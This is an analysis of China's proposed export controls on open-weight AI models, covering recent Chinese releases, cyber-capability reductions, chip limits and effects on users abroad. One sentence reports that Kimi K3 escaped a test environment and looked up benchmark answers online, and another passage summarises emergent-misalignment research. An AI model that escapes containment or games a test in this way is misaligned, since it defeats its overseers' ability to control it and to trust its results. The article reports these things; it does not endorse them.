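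The authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The order to undo the sale was one sentence long and gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. O'Melveny calls it the first time China has used these investment rules, in force since 2021, to undo a completed deal.

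Manus confirmed to its users on 11 August that it was separating from Meta. The intervention is therefore very well documented, but there is less evidence of the motive. O'Melveny thinks the timing was "hardly accidental", given US-Chinese competition over AI, but no official has said that the order was meant to win anything from Washington.

### AI entries already in the catalogue

Some older entries could arguably have covered open-weight models years ago, because large language models can do some of the work these entries describe. The July 2025 catalogue restricts technology for discovering software vulnerabilities and for writing and injecting malicious code. It also restricts technology that translates from Chinese into foreign languages with a score above 4.5 out of 5 on a machine-translation scale.

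Chinese developers published such models throughout 2025 and 2026, and there is no public sign that MOFCOM asked them to get a licence. The ministries either thought these entries didn't apply to general-purpose models or chose not to enforce them. If they chose not to enforce them, this is the closest precedent for Beijing having a power over open weights and not using it. Otherwise, it is a poor guide to the future, because the draft names large models explicitly.

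Many other entries in the catalogue have little to do with rivalry between states. They include giant panda breeding, the making of Xuan paper for calligraphy and the acupuncture points used for anaesthesia in brain surgery, so a technology's listing doesn't mean that Beijing has plans for it.

### How far the comparison carries

These cases support the reserve-power view better than the other explanations, but only for some kinds of transfer. Most catalogue entries have led to no visible dispute, and central authorities have stepped in when a prominent deal or a quarrel with Washington gave them a reason. The TikTok and Manus cases both concerned the sale of a successful Chinese product to a foreign owner. They are therefore a better guide to how Beijing would treat another such sale, or a private licence for an unpublished model, than an open release.

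Export controls on a mineral give the government continuing leverage. A magnet factory needs new supplies every month, so MOFCOM can approve the March shipment, hold back the April one and release it when the other government makes a concession. Controls on a production process give it less leverage. Engineers abroad keep what they have learned, but the transfer takes months of drawings, equipment deliveries and visits, and officials can interrupt it. An open-weight release can be complete within hours, and published weights cannot be recalled, so MOFCOM can act only before each release.

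Open weights cannot be recalled once released, which makes them a poor means of putting sudden pressure on another country. This could also make officials more cautious, because they could not limit the damage from a mistaken approval as they can with magnets, by refusing the next shipment. A ministry used to correcting its decisions later might therefore want more time before a release than its record with minerals would suggest.

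The automatic licence for open publication weakens the comparison further, because the earlier entries on recommendation algorithms, rare earths and battery materials contain no such licence. The nearest equivalent is in the dual-use system, where an exporter of low-risk goods or small quantities can get a certificate by registering and reporting the export. The Canadian Trade Commissioner Service calls this procedure streamlined, but it was not designed for files that anyone in the world can copy.

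## What Chinese developers have released since 16 October 2026

Chinese developers have kept publishing weights under interim registration. Between 16 October and 4 December 2026 they released at least six notable open-weight models, one of them well above the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters. In the same period they released two other models of that size without weights, and several developers weakened their models' hacking skills before release. Both developments could be signs of official pressure, but they also have other explanations.

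| Model | Developer | Launch | Total parameters | Weights | Frontier threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | About 17 October | 552 billion | Open, MIT licence | Not on size |
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | October | 428 billion | Open since 23 October | Not on size |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October | 2.8 trillion | Open since early November, own licence | Size and ranking |
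| Hy4 | Tencent | 4 November | 770 billion | Open since 20 November, Apache 2.0 licence | Not on size |
| Hy4 flash | Tencent | 16 November | Smaller than Hy4 | Open since 18 November | Not on size |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 November | 2.4 trillion | Closed | Size |
| M4 | MiniMax | 3 December | 2.74 trillion | Promised | Size |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 4 December | 35 billion | Open | Not on size |

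Three of these models exceed 2 trillion parameters, and users abroad can download only one of them. All five smaller models are open-weight. Some of them might still meet the ranking test, depending on which ranking MOFCOM chose.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most informative release because, if officials had wanted to hold back one Chinese model this autumn, it was the obvious choice. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. No model with open or promised weights had come so close to the top. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. The wait was about twelve days, compared with eleven for Kimi K3 in July.

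The release of K3.1 Pro is only limited evidence that officials would permit a new large model. In its launch post, Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Anyone could already download K3, so officials were permitting an improvement to an available model, which is an easier decision than permitting a new large one.

Tencent took longer to release the weights of Hy4. Tencent (2026) promised them "in the coming days" when it launched the model on 4 November, and published them sixteen days later, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). In August Tencent (2026) had released a preview version of the same size and published its weights the same day. But Hy4 came with a safety evaluation card, and Tencent had said it would pay particular attention to cybersecurity and biological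 safety. Hy4 is also far below the size limit. Tencent's own testing is therefore a more likely cause of the wait than MOFCOM. The weights of the smaller Hy4 flash took only two days, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

The table omits DeepSeek's larger model, V4.1-Pro. DeepSeek mentioned in September that it was coming, but doesn't appear to have released it by early December. The company gave no release date, so it hasn't missed a public deadline.

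### The two registrations

Yuyuan Tantian posted about the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations late on 22 October, and 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported them shortly before midnight. In the Chinese wording, the companies had gone through the registration formalities and "completed" open release and licensed use overseas. In the English version that Stan quotes, they "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like a grant from the ministry. English headlines then used "approval" and "cleared".

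Those words overstate what happened, because interim registration only informs MOFCOM of an export, whereas a licence under the revised catalogue would permit it. The two registrations show that the procedure can handle open releases and takes less than a week. It isn't clear from them whether anyone in the ministry examined the models, or how the ministry would treat a licence application.

STAR Market Daily reported, without naming a source, that MiniMax's registration covered some recently released models and some forthcoming ones, for both open release and overseas licensing, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash on 23 October, the day after the post, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). M4, which followed in December, is the most obvious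 candidate for one of the forthcoming models. There is no similar account of what DeepSeek's registration covered. The public knows of the registrations only from state media and an unnamed source.

It is a little puzzling that these two companies registered first, because M3.1 Flash and V4.1-Flash have only about a fifth and a quarter of the parameters that would restrict them on size alone. The companies may have been registering larger models that they had not yet launched. They may also have judged that the entries on agents or software vulnerabilities covered their coding models, in which case the rules apply to more than the models above the frontier thresholds. Or their lawyers may have chosen to register as a precaution, even if it wasn't required.

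Moonshot had the clearest duty to register because K3.1 Pro meets two of the thresholds. The press has not reported any public statement about registration from Moonshot, Tencent or Alibaba. Moonshot probably registered without announcing it, so the lack of news is very weak evidence about whether a company registered.

### GLM-5.3 and hacking skills

The open model that drew the most attention for its hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out before the draft. Z.ai released it on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The weights had been public for seven weeks when the ministries published their proposal, although the article's title suggests the two events happened at the same time.

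The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that GLM-5.3 was the best at hacking of the open-weight models it evaluated, and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic's tests showed a smaller gap. In one, GLM-5.3 completed an attack on a software flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In another, which had 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview did so in 6 percent. Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, while Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3.

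Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, although officials had been discussing limits with the company since at least early July. This weakens one defence of the closure view, that earlier Chinese models were not yet dangerous enough for Beijing to stop. Officials may have regretted the release afterwards. Z.ai said the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected in the last stage of training, and the ministries might have written or tightened the cyber entries in response, although the draft doesn't name the model.

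凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) includes test results for GLM-5.4, a newer Z.ai model. The results show that testers can use the model, but not that anyone can download it.

After the draft, developers began to advertise limits on their models' cyber abilities. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Business Standard, 2026). Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber functions before release. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept training data about finding and fixing software flaws but removed data meant to improve attacks. MiniMax followed in December, and says that the public version of M4 has some cyber abilities reduced and that a separate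 edition will go only to approved security research institutions, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*.

"Weaker" here means weaker than the developer could have made the model, not weaker than the previous model. Even after the cuts, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's in-house exploitation tasks as K3, so someone who downloads it gets a much better hacking tool.

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own models. Moonshot is the only one of the four known to have published scores with and without the cuts, and it did so for one model, using its own test. Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax describe what they did but not how much difference it made. The reports agree well enough to show that the practice has spread.

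### Whether the draft caused the cuts

Bloomberg presents the cuts as following the government's proposal, and the proposal could plausibly have caused them. The draft would ban exports of malicious-code technology outright, so a developer that wants to publish a strong coding model has good reason to make it resemble such technology as little as possible. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls.

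The timing counts against this explanation. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the ministries published the draft. It had removed the material before training and had also trained a version with the material left in, for comparison. A company could hardly do all that in seven days for a model of this size, so Moonshot must have decided on the cuts before the draft came out.

Moonshot could still have acted on early knowledge of the rules, since officials consulted leading companies before publishing the draft. If it saw the malicious-code entry in the summer, that entry could have shaped the model, but there is no direct evidence of this.

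Moonshot's own explanation is different, and its test results are consistent with it. Constantin reports that the company did not want K3.1 Pro to push the limits of what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, scored 85.7 percent. The uncut K3.1 Pro would have exceeded that score, and the published version falls just short of it. A company would aim for about this level if it didn't want to be blamed for adding to the danger. Concern about a ban on malicious-code technology is a less likely main motive, because a model that solves four fifths of exploitation tasks is still very capable of attack.

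Developers had several other reasons for caution. In August K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. American companies had been restricting their most cyber-capable systems for months. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level where they could do real harm. This suggests that at least some of the people making these decisions believe the danger is real.

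Alibaba's case is evidence against the draft being the main cause. Qwen4-Max is closed, and the draft doesn't treat service access as an export, so Alibaba could have kept the attack data without breaching the proposed rules if it sold access only through an API from China. The draft might still have influenced the decision if Alibaba plans to run Qwen4-Max in its data centres abroad, which would be an export, or to use the same training data for the open Qwen4 models. But ordinary protection against misuse explains the decision at least as well.

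China's government probably influenced these choices, though more through a year of signals than through the draft alone. In early November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission said the country intended to build security measures into the development process, and the commission was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. The draft very likely reinforced a change that companies had already begun. The evidence for the draft's influence would be stronger if a developer sold the full version of a model inside China while publishing only a weakened one. MiniMax's restricted edition of M4 comes closest, but the company limits it to approved institutions, and the public description does not restrict it to Chinese ones.

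Even so, this is the clearest case so far in which the draft may have changed what foreigners can download. The weights came out on time and under the usual licence, but some abilities are missing.

### Commercial reasons to keep a model closed

Qwen4-Max is the most prominent model of the period that foreigners can't download. Its release is a less sharp break from earlier Qwen flagships than Stan suggests. Alibaba had already sold Qwen 3 Max only through an API, and it had not released open weights for Qwen3.8 when it previewed that model in July (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*).

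Alibaba has a strong commercial reason to publish the weights of its small models but not its largest. Hardly any customers can run a 2.4-trillion-parameter model on their own machines. If Alibaba published the weights, the main users would be rival cloud companies, which could sell the model without paying to train it. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, and a rival host might charge less.

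By contrast, Alibaba would earn little by selling access to small models that people can run at home, and it gains users by giving them away. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, and a compressed version fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026). 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported on the day of the Qwen4-Max launch that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow as open releases, and the first came out eighteen days later.

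Companies that withhold models for commercial reasons withhold mainly their largest ones, and a restrictive use of the frontier thresholds would also affect mainly the largest models, so a pattern of closed large models and open small ones fits either explanation. Moonshot's decision to publish K3.1 Pro shows that no general ban, formal or informal, on publishing models above 2 trillion parameters was in force. Alibaba could therefore very probably have published Qwen4-Max if it had wanted to. Business incentives to publish also differ between companies. A free flagship model would undercut sales at Alibaba's large cloud division, whereas Moonshot's reputation abroad depends largely on its open models.

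A short delay can be profitable as well. Until a developer releases the weights, every customer who wants the model has to buy access from the developer. MiniMax has given a different reason for holding back M4, saying it will release the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. That may be entirely true. But the wait also gives MiniMax some weeks as the only seller of a model that Artificial Analysis places level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 points each, and that costs less than half as much per task. (K3.1 Pro had 55 points in October, so the firm has presumably revised its index, a reminder of how much the draft's ranking test depends on which ranking officials use and when.)

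DeepSeek, which has long been the company least interested in revenue, may come under similar pressure. Stan mentions reports that it raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and investors who put in that much usually want a return. What DeepSeek has published so far shows no sign of this pressure. On 20 October, four days after the ministries proposed the controls, it released the internal software it uses to run its models efficiently, according to a headline in 第一财经.

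### Limits on computing power

A shortage of chips can also delay a Chinese model. The US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for years, and Chinese companies got around this partly by renting the chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November blocks such rentals, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips were likely to be diverted, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

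Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that if Washington firmly enforces its controls, including those on smuggling, and withdraws the export licences it has given for Nvidia's H200 chips, computing power installed in the United States would be twelve times what is available to Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio could be between five and seventeen, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between firm enforcement and a deal with Beijing is more likely, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

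The shortage of AI chips affected some companies before the draft rule did. On 5 November TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under American pressure. MiniMax subtitled its M4 announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints". DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next generation, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Moving a large training run to unfamiliar hardware means rewriting and testing a lot of software, so V5 could be late even if Chinese officials do not object to it.

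The rule can't have caused what happened in the first half of November. Alibaba announced the closed Qwen4-Max three days before the rule took effect, and training a large model takes months. Any effect on new models will mostly show in 2027, when the ministries are also likely to adopt the catalogue. If large Chinese open models have become rarer by mid-2027, it will be hard to tell whether Washington's rule or Beijing's catalogue is the cause.

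It should still be possible to tell these causes apart in many cases. A chip shortage delays a model whether or not the developer plans to release the weights. Once the model is finished, the shortage gives the developer no obvious reason to withhold the weights and some reason to publish them, because other companies can then supply the chips to run it. So if a model is late but its weights are released, a chip shortage is a good explanation. If the model launches on schedule as a service and the weights are never released, the cause is more likely commercial or official. The distinction isn't perfect, because scarce chips also make training more expensive, and a developer with higher costs has more to recover through paid access.

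### How far seven weeks of releases can settle the matter

Chinese developers have continued to publish weights under interim registration, with no slowdown that outsiders can detect. The wait between launch and open release was about as long for K3.1 Pro as it was for K3 before the draft. The longest completed wait, sixteen days for Hy4, is close to the two weeks Z.ai took with GLM-5.3 in August.

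They are much less use for choosing between the three views of Beijing's intentions. The evidence can be put in the form of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(release | closure) / P(release | no closure)

Suppose someone gave the closure view a one-in-three chance before October, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose they also thought a government bent on closure had an even chance of quietly stopping K3.1 Pro, while any other government would almost certainly have allowed it. The model's release then halves the odds to 1 to 4, or a one-in-five chance. But an even chance of intervention is a high estimate, because officials had no licensing power yet, Moonshot had publicly promised the weights, and the older K3 was already out. With a lower estimate, the release changes the odds much less. It also doesn't help decide between the view that the draft protects open release and the view that Beijing is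 reserving a power, since the release was expected under both.

Developers had also finished or nearly finished training most of these models by 16 October, and had planned their launches under the old rules. Decisions about what to train next, and whether to release its weights, will show in models that come out well into 2027.

M4 is the next case to watch because it exceeds the size limit and MiniMax has promised to release the weights. The company may already have registered it. Unlike K3.1 Pro, M4 isn't described as an upgrade of a model that anyone can already download. If the weights appear around the turn of the year, MiniMax will be the second developer to publish a model of more than 2 trillion parameters under the interim rules. If it finishes its safety evaluations and the weights still don't appear, outsiders will have to work out whether the company chose to withhold them or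 officials in Beijing made it do so.

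## What developers and research institutions abroad could lose

No version of the catalogue can switch off a Chinese model that people abroad have already downloaded. The files don't contact their developer when they run, so Kimi K3 will work as well on a server in Toronto in 2030 as it does today, provided somebody keeps the files and software that can run them. Users abroad could lose access to future models, along with some kinds of help and cooperation from Chinese laboratories. Most start-ups and research institutions abroad could carry on with little change. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that the stakes could be "even more devastating" for them than for the Chinese AI industry, which may be true of a few.

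### Why nobody can withdraw published weights

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese open model, the obvious chokepoint is the upload, because until then one company holds the files and can withhold them. Once they are uploaded, copies spread faster than officials can act. At four bits per parameter, the files for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, come to about 1.4 terabytes. A cloud company with a 10-gigabit connection could copy them in 19 minutes, and a university with a tenth of that speed in about three hours.

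Developers have withdrawn open-weight models before, but too late to stop them from circulating. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published an open-weight model called WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Some users who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again, which the licence allowed.

Sherman (2026) finds in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, shipped it abroad lawfully and scanned it there. American rules on model weights have so far exempted open weights for much the same reason. According to Tech Policy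 Press, nobody can practically contain their distribution once they are published.

The permission to use a downloaded model generally lasts as well. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no expiry date and no clause allowing the developer to revoke it. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Tencent chose for Hy4, expressly makes its copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company that depends on that model should check which events would end its rights. The draft does not require foreigners to give up licences they already hold.

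MOFCOM could press a Chinese developer to remove its own page from Hugging Face, though it can't order Hugging Face, an American company, to delete a file. If the page were removed, servers that download the model from it every time they start could no longer do so. Companies can avoid this by keeping a private copy of the model, along with its checksum, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. A user who later had to rely on a stranger's copy could use the checksum to tell whether somebody had tampered with it.

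### What Beijing could still withhold

The largest possible loss is access to the next generation of top models. Most small and mid-sized models fall below the frontier thresholds, so their developers would not need permission to publish them.

Users abroad could also lose improvements to large models. A developer can't change weights that others have already downloaded, so it has to publish new ones, and for a restricted model that is a new export. Suppose researchers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro tended to write a certain kind of insecure code. Moonshot could correct the fault for its API customers the same day, but people running their own copies would have to wait for the new weights to be licensed for export. In the meantime, they could filter the model's output or fine-tune the model to remove the fault, though few organisations have the hardware to fine-tune a model of that size. Fixes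 to the software that runs the models are much less exposed, because many users rely on open-source programs such as vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley.

Some companies want more than the public files and pay a developer for an unreleased model, or for engineers to install a model and adapt it to the company's data. These arrangements can involve private licences and unpublished know-how, which the draft treats less favourably than open release. Ting Peng, the trade lawyer quoted by China Money Network, noted that the registration duty already covers intellectual-property transactions as well as traditional technology transfers. When the possible controls first became public in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* listed future partnerships among the things that would become less certain for foreign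 businesses.

Joint research has a similar problem. Laboratories can discuss published papers and models freely, but a Chinese group that sends an unfinished large model or its private training methods to a partner abroad may be exporting a controlled technology. MOFCOM has promised easier treatment for joint research that uses foreign resources. Even so, a cautious university might limit its projects to published models to avoid a dispute over Chinese export law. This loss would be hard to measure because nobody counts the projects that laboratories decide not to start.

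### How fast a frozen model falls behind

A user who can't get new models keeps an old one while everyone else's improve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024. If *d* is the doubling time in months, then the best model will, after *t* months, handle tasks longer than a frozen one can by a factor of:

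2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of seven months, the factor is about 1.8 after six months and 3.3 after a year. With a doubling time of four months, it is about 2.8 after six months and 8 after a year. The trend covers only software work and describes the best models of each period, which were mostly closed.

More recently, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro did more than twice as well as K3 on the company's exploitation tasks, so a security team that had stayed with K3 would have been using a much weaker tool within about three months.

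These figures overstate the loss for most users in two ways. First, a model that sorts invoices correctly doesn't get worse at it when a better model appears. It won't know about events after its training, but a user can supply recent documents with each question. Second, the right comparison is with the best model a user can still get, rather than the best in the world. If an American or European open model were six months behind the Chinese one that Beijing withheld, the user would lose about six months of progress, and would catch up further whenever that substitute improved.

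### Three users and three outcomes

The cases below use invented users to illustrate three possible outcomes. In the first, automatic licences work as MOFCOM has promised. In the second, every model above the frontier thresholds waits six months for a licence. In the third and harshest, Chinese developers publish no models above the thresholds.

| User | Automatic licences work | Six-month delays | No releases above the thresholds |
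|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that fine-tunes a mid-sized model | No loss | Little or no loss | Little loss |
| Cloud host that serves the largest open model | No loss beyond the usual short wait | New models arrive late, after many customers have chosen a supplier | Its main product slowly becomes obsolete |
| University group that studies model internals | No loss | Late start on the newest large models | No access to the internals of new large models |

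The Warsaw start-up fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B to process insurance claims. The model has less than a fiftieth of the parameters at which the draft would restrict a model for its size, so the start-up would probably get the next version on time in all three outcomes. Developers often train small models on the answers of their larger ones, and the draft wouldn't interrupt this, because the large model can stay in China. The start-up would have a problem if its base model ranked among the world's top ten, or if MOFCOM applied the entries on agents to ordinary models. The bigger risk is probably that Alibaba will start charging for the models it now gives away.

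The cloud host in Frankfurt sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. At four bits per parameter, the model's weights exceed the roughly 1.1 terabytes of memory in a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, so the host needs at least two such servers for each copy. It recovers the cost of the servers by attracting customers soon after a release. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro about three months after K3. If it kept up that pace and each licence took six months, the host's newest model would always be about two versions behind the one Moonshot sold through its API.

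Moonshot could sell API access to Kimi even if it never released the weights, because the draft does not restrict API access. The Frankfurt company would therefore lose customers to its own supplier. It would keep most of the value of its investment because its chips can run other models, but customers who came for Kimi might not stay to use another model.

The university group in Montreal studies how language models represent false statements. The outcomes would not affect most of its work, which uses models small enough to run on its own machines. They matter only if the group wants to know whether its findings also hold in the largest models.

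### Why researchers need the weights

Most start-ups can accept a cheap API in place of a downloaded model, but the Montreal group can't, because it studies what happens inside models and needs the weights to do so. An API returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next words. With the weights, researchers can record the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a sentence, and look for a pattern that accompanies, say, a false answer. They can then remove or strengthen that pattern while the model runs and see whether the answers change.

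Researchers now routinely use Chinese models for such work. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that some of them then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and, among the open models, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Outsiders could study only GPT-4o's answers, but they could also examine the internal workings of the Qwen models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced a similar effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that corresponded to the harmful behaviour. Removing that direction greatly reduced the behaviour, even in versions of the model that they had fine-tuned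 on different data.

Safety testing also depends on access to weights, because testers need to know what an attacker could do after fine-tuning a model or removing its safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to an August article by CNAS (2026). In those tests, a DeepSeek model never refused to help with hacking or online fraud, while similar American models almost always refused. When the weights are public, a government laboratory can run such tests on its own machines without revealing their contents to the developer.

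Researchers may be unable to reproduce results obtained through an API if the company later changes or retires the model, as DeepSeek did in September with four days' notice. A downloaded model does not change, so other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly. This stability is an advantage in research, and a good deal of work in 2025 used the Qwen2.5 models of September 2024 although newer ones were available.

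Researchers may have relied too heavily on one family of models, Qwen. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or for the OLMo models of Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Some training methods that seemed to work on Qwen may therefore have drawn out what those models had already learned. If Chinese releases became less reliable, research groups would have a reason to test their findings on more families, which would benefit the field.

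The serious loss would be the strongest models, because some abilities, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, appear mainly in them. If nobody published the weights of these models, only the companies that own them and outsiders they gave access to could study how such abilities work. Few university groups can afford to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so not many would be directly affected, but other researchers and governments rely on those groups' findings.

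### Open models from outside China

Most users of small and mid-sized Chinese models could find a substitute. The table compares two Chinese models from autumn 2026 with established open models from five Western developers, several of which have since released newer models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own |
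| V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | October 2026 | 552 billion | MIT |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France) | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | November 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | About 32 billion | Nvidia's own |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | March 2025 | 27 billion | Google's own |

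Similar alternatives are available for Chinese models with around 30 billion parameters. Nemotron 3 Nano has nearly the same design as Qwen4-35B-A3B, with about 3 billion parameters active at a time, and Nvidia permits commercial use. Gemma 3 comes with a list of prohibited uses that a company's lawyers would need to read. The Warsaw start-up could use either model, though it might be somewhat less accurate on the company's claims.

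Olmo 3 is a better choice than any Chinese model for some research, because Ai2 also publishes the training data, the code and versions of the model saved during training. A researcher who wants to know why the model gives a false answer can search the text it was trained on. Ai2 reported that its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model performed almost as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size.

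Substitutes for the largest Chinese models are much harder to find. Mistral said that Large 3 entered sixth among open models on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, its closed model from spring 2025, so gpt-oss-120b was far behind the best models by late 2026. The gap could narrow. Nvidia is working with other developers to expand access to open models, according to Business Standard's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). When Nvidia introduced the Nemotron 3 series, it also announced a version with about 500 billion parameters.

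Some of these substitutes were themselves trained partly on the output of Chinese models. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models in 2025 partly on answers written by DeepSeek's R1. R1's licence allows this, while the terms of the leading American closed models generally forbid customers to train competing models on those models' answers. If the strongest Chinese models stopped being open, Western developers of open models would lose a free source of training material, and their progress might slow a little.

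### Restrictions by Western governments

Governments abroad could also restrict their own users' access to Chinese models. On 20 October, four days after the Chinese ministries published the draft, the US Department of Homeland Security announced an order that federal civilian agencies stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order was originally dated 24 July, so it wasn't a response to the draft. The order exempts national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions.

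The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A software company that sells to a federal agency would therefore have to replace a DeepSeek model in its product, even one that runs entirely on American servers. It isn't clear whether the phrase also covers a model that somebody else trained on R1's answers. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects agencies to have trouble tracking these third-party products, and notes that the order doesn't apply to private computers or personal use.

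China's commerce ministry protested the same day. It described the order as a move against Chinese AI companies in general and promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order names DeepSeek and its affiliates, so an agency's supplier could still use Qwen or Kimi.

Broader American restrictions have been under discussion since the summer. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described the Trump administration as certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which bars Americans from exporting controlled goods and technology to listed companies without a licence. By mid-October, the administration had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A listing wouldn't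 by itself forbid Americans to download a model, because the list controls what leaves the United States. But it would make joint research harder, and cautious companies might drop the models anyway.

The White House left open models out of the AI framework it released in the summer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the framework as a voluntary arrangement with AI developers that was never meant for laboratories in rival countries, so the administration still had to decide what to do about Chinese models. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, including open models, but it did not become law.

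Supporters of tighter rules have a reasonable case. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, mandatory safety reviews mean little unless governments can also restrict dangerous models that fail them, including open ones. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in the same article, objects that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is probably right about who would obey, since universities and banks follow the law and a criminal can download the files from a server in another country.

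American technology companies oppose a ban and said so in a letter, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. OpenAI signed it a few days after the others. In August, Microsoft (2026) posted an industry letter that called open weights an important part of the foundation for American leadership in AI. Several of these companies have a commercial interest in open models because they sell computing power to people who run them.

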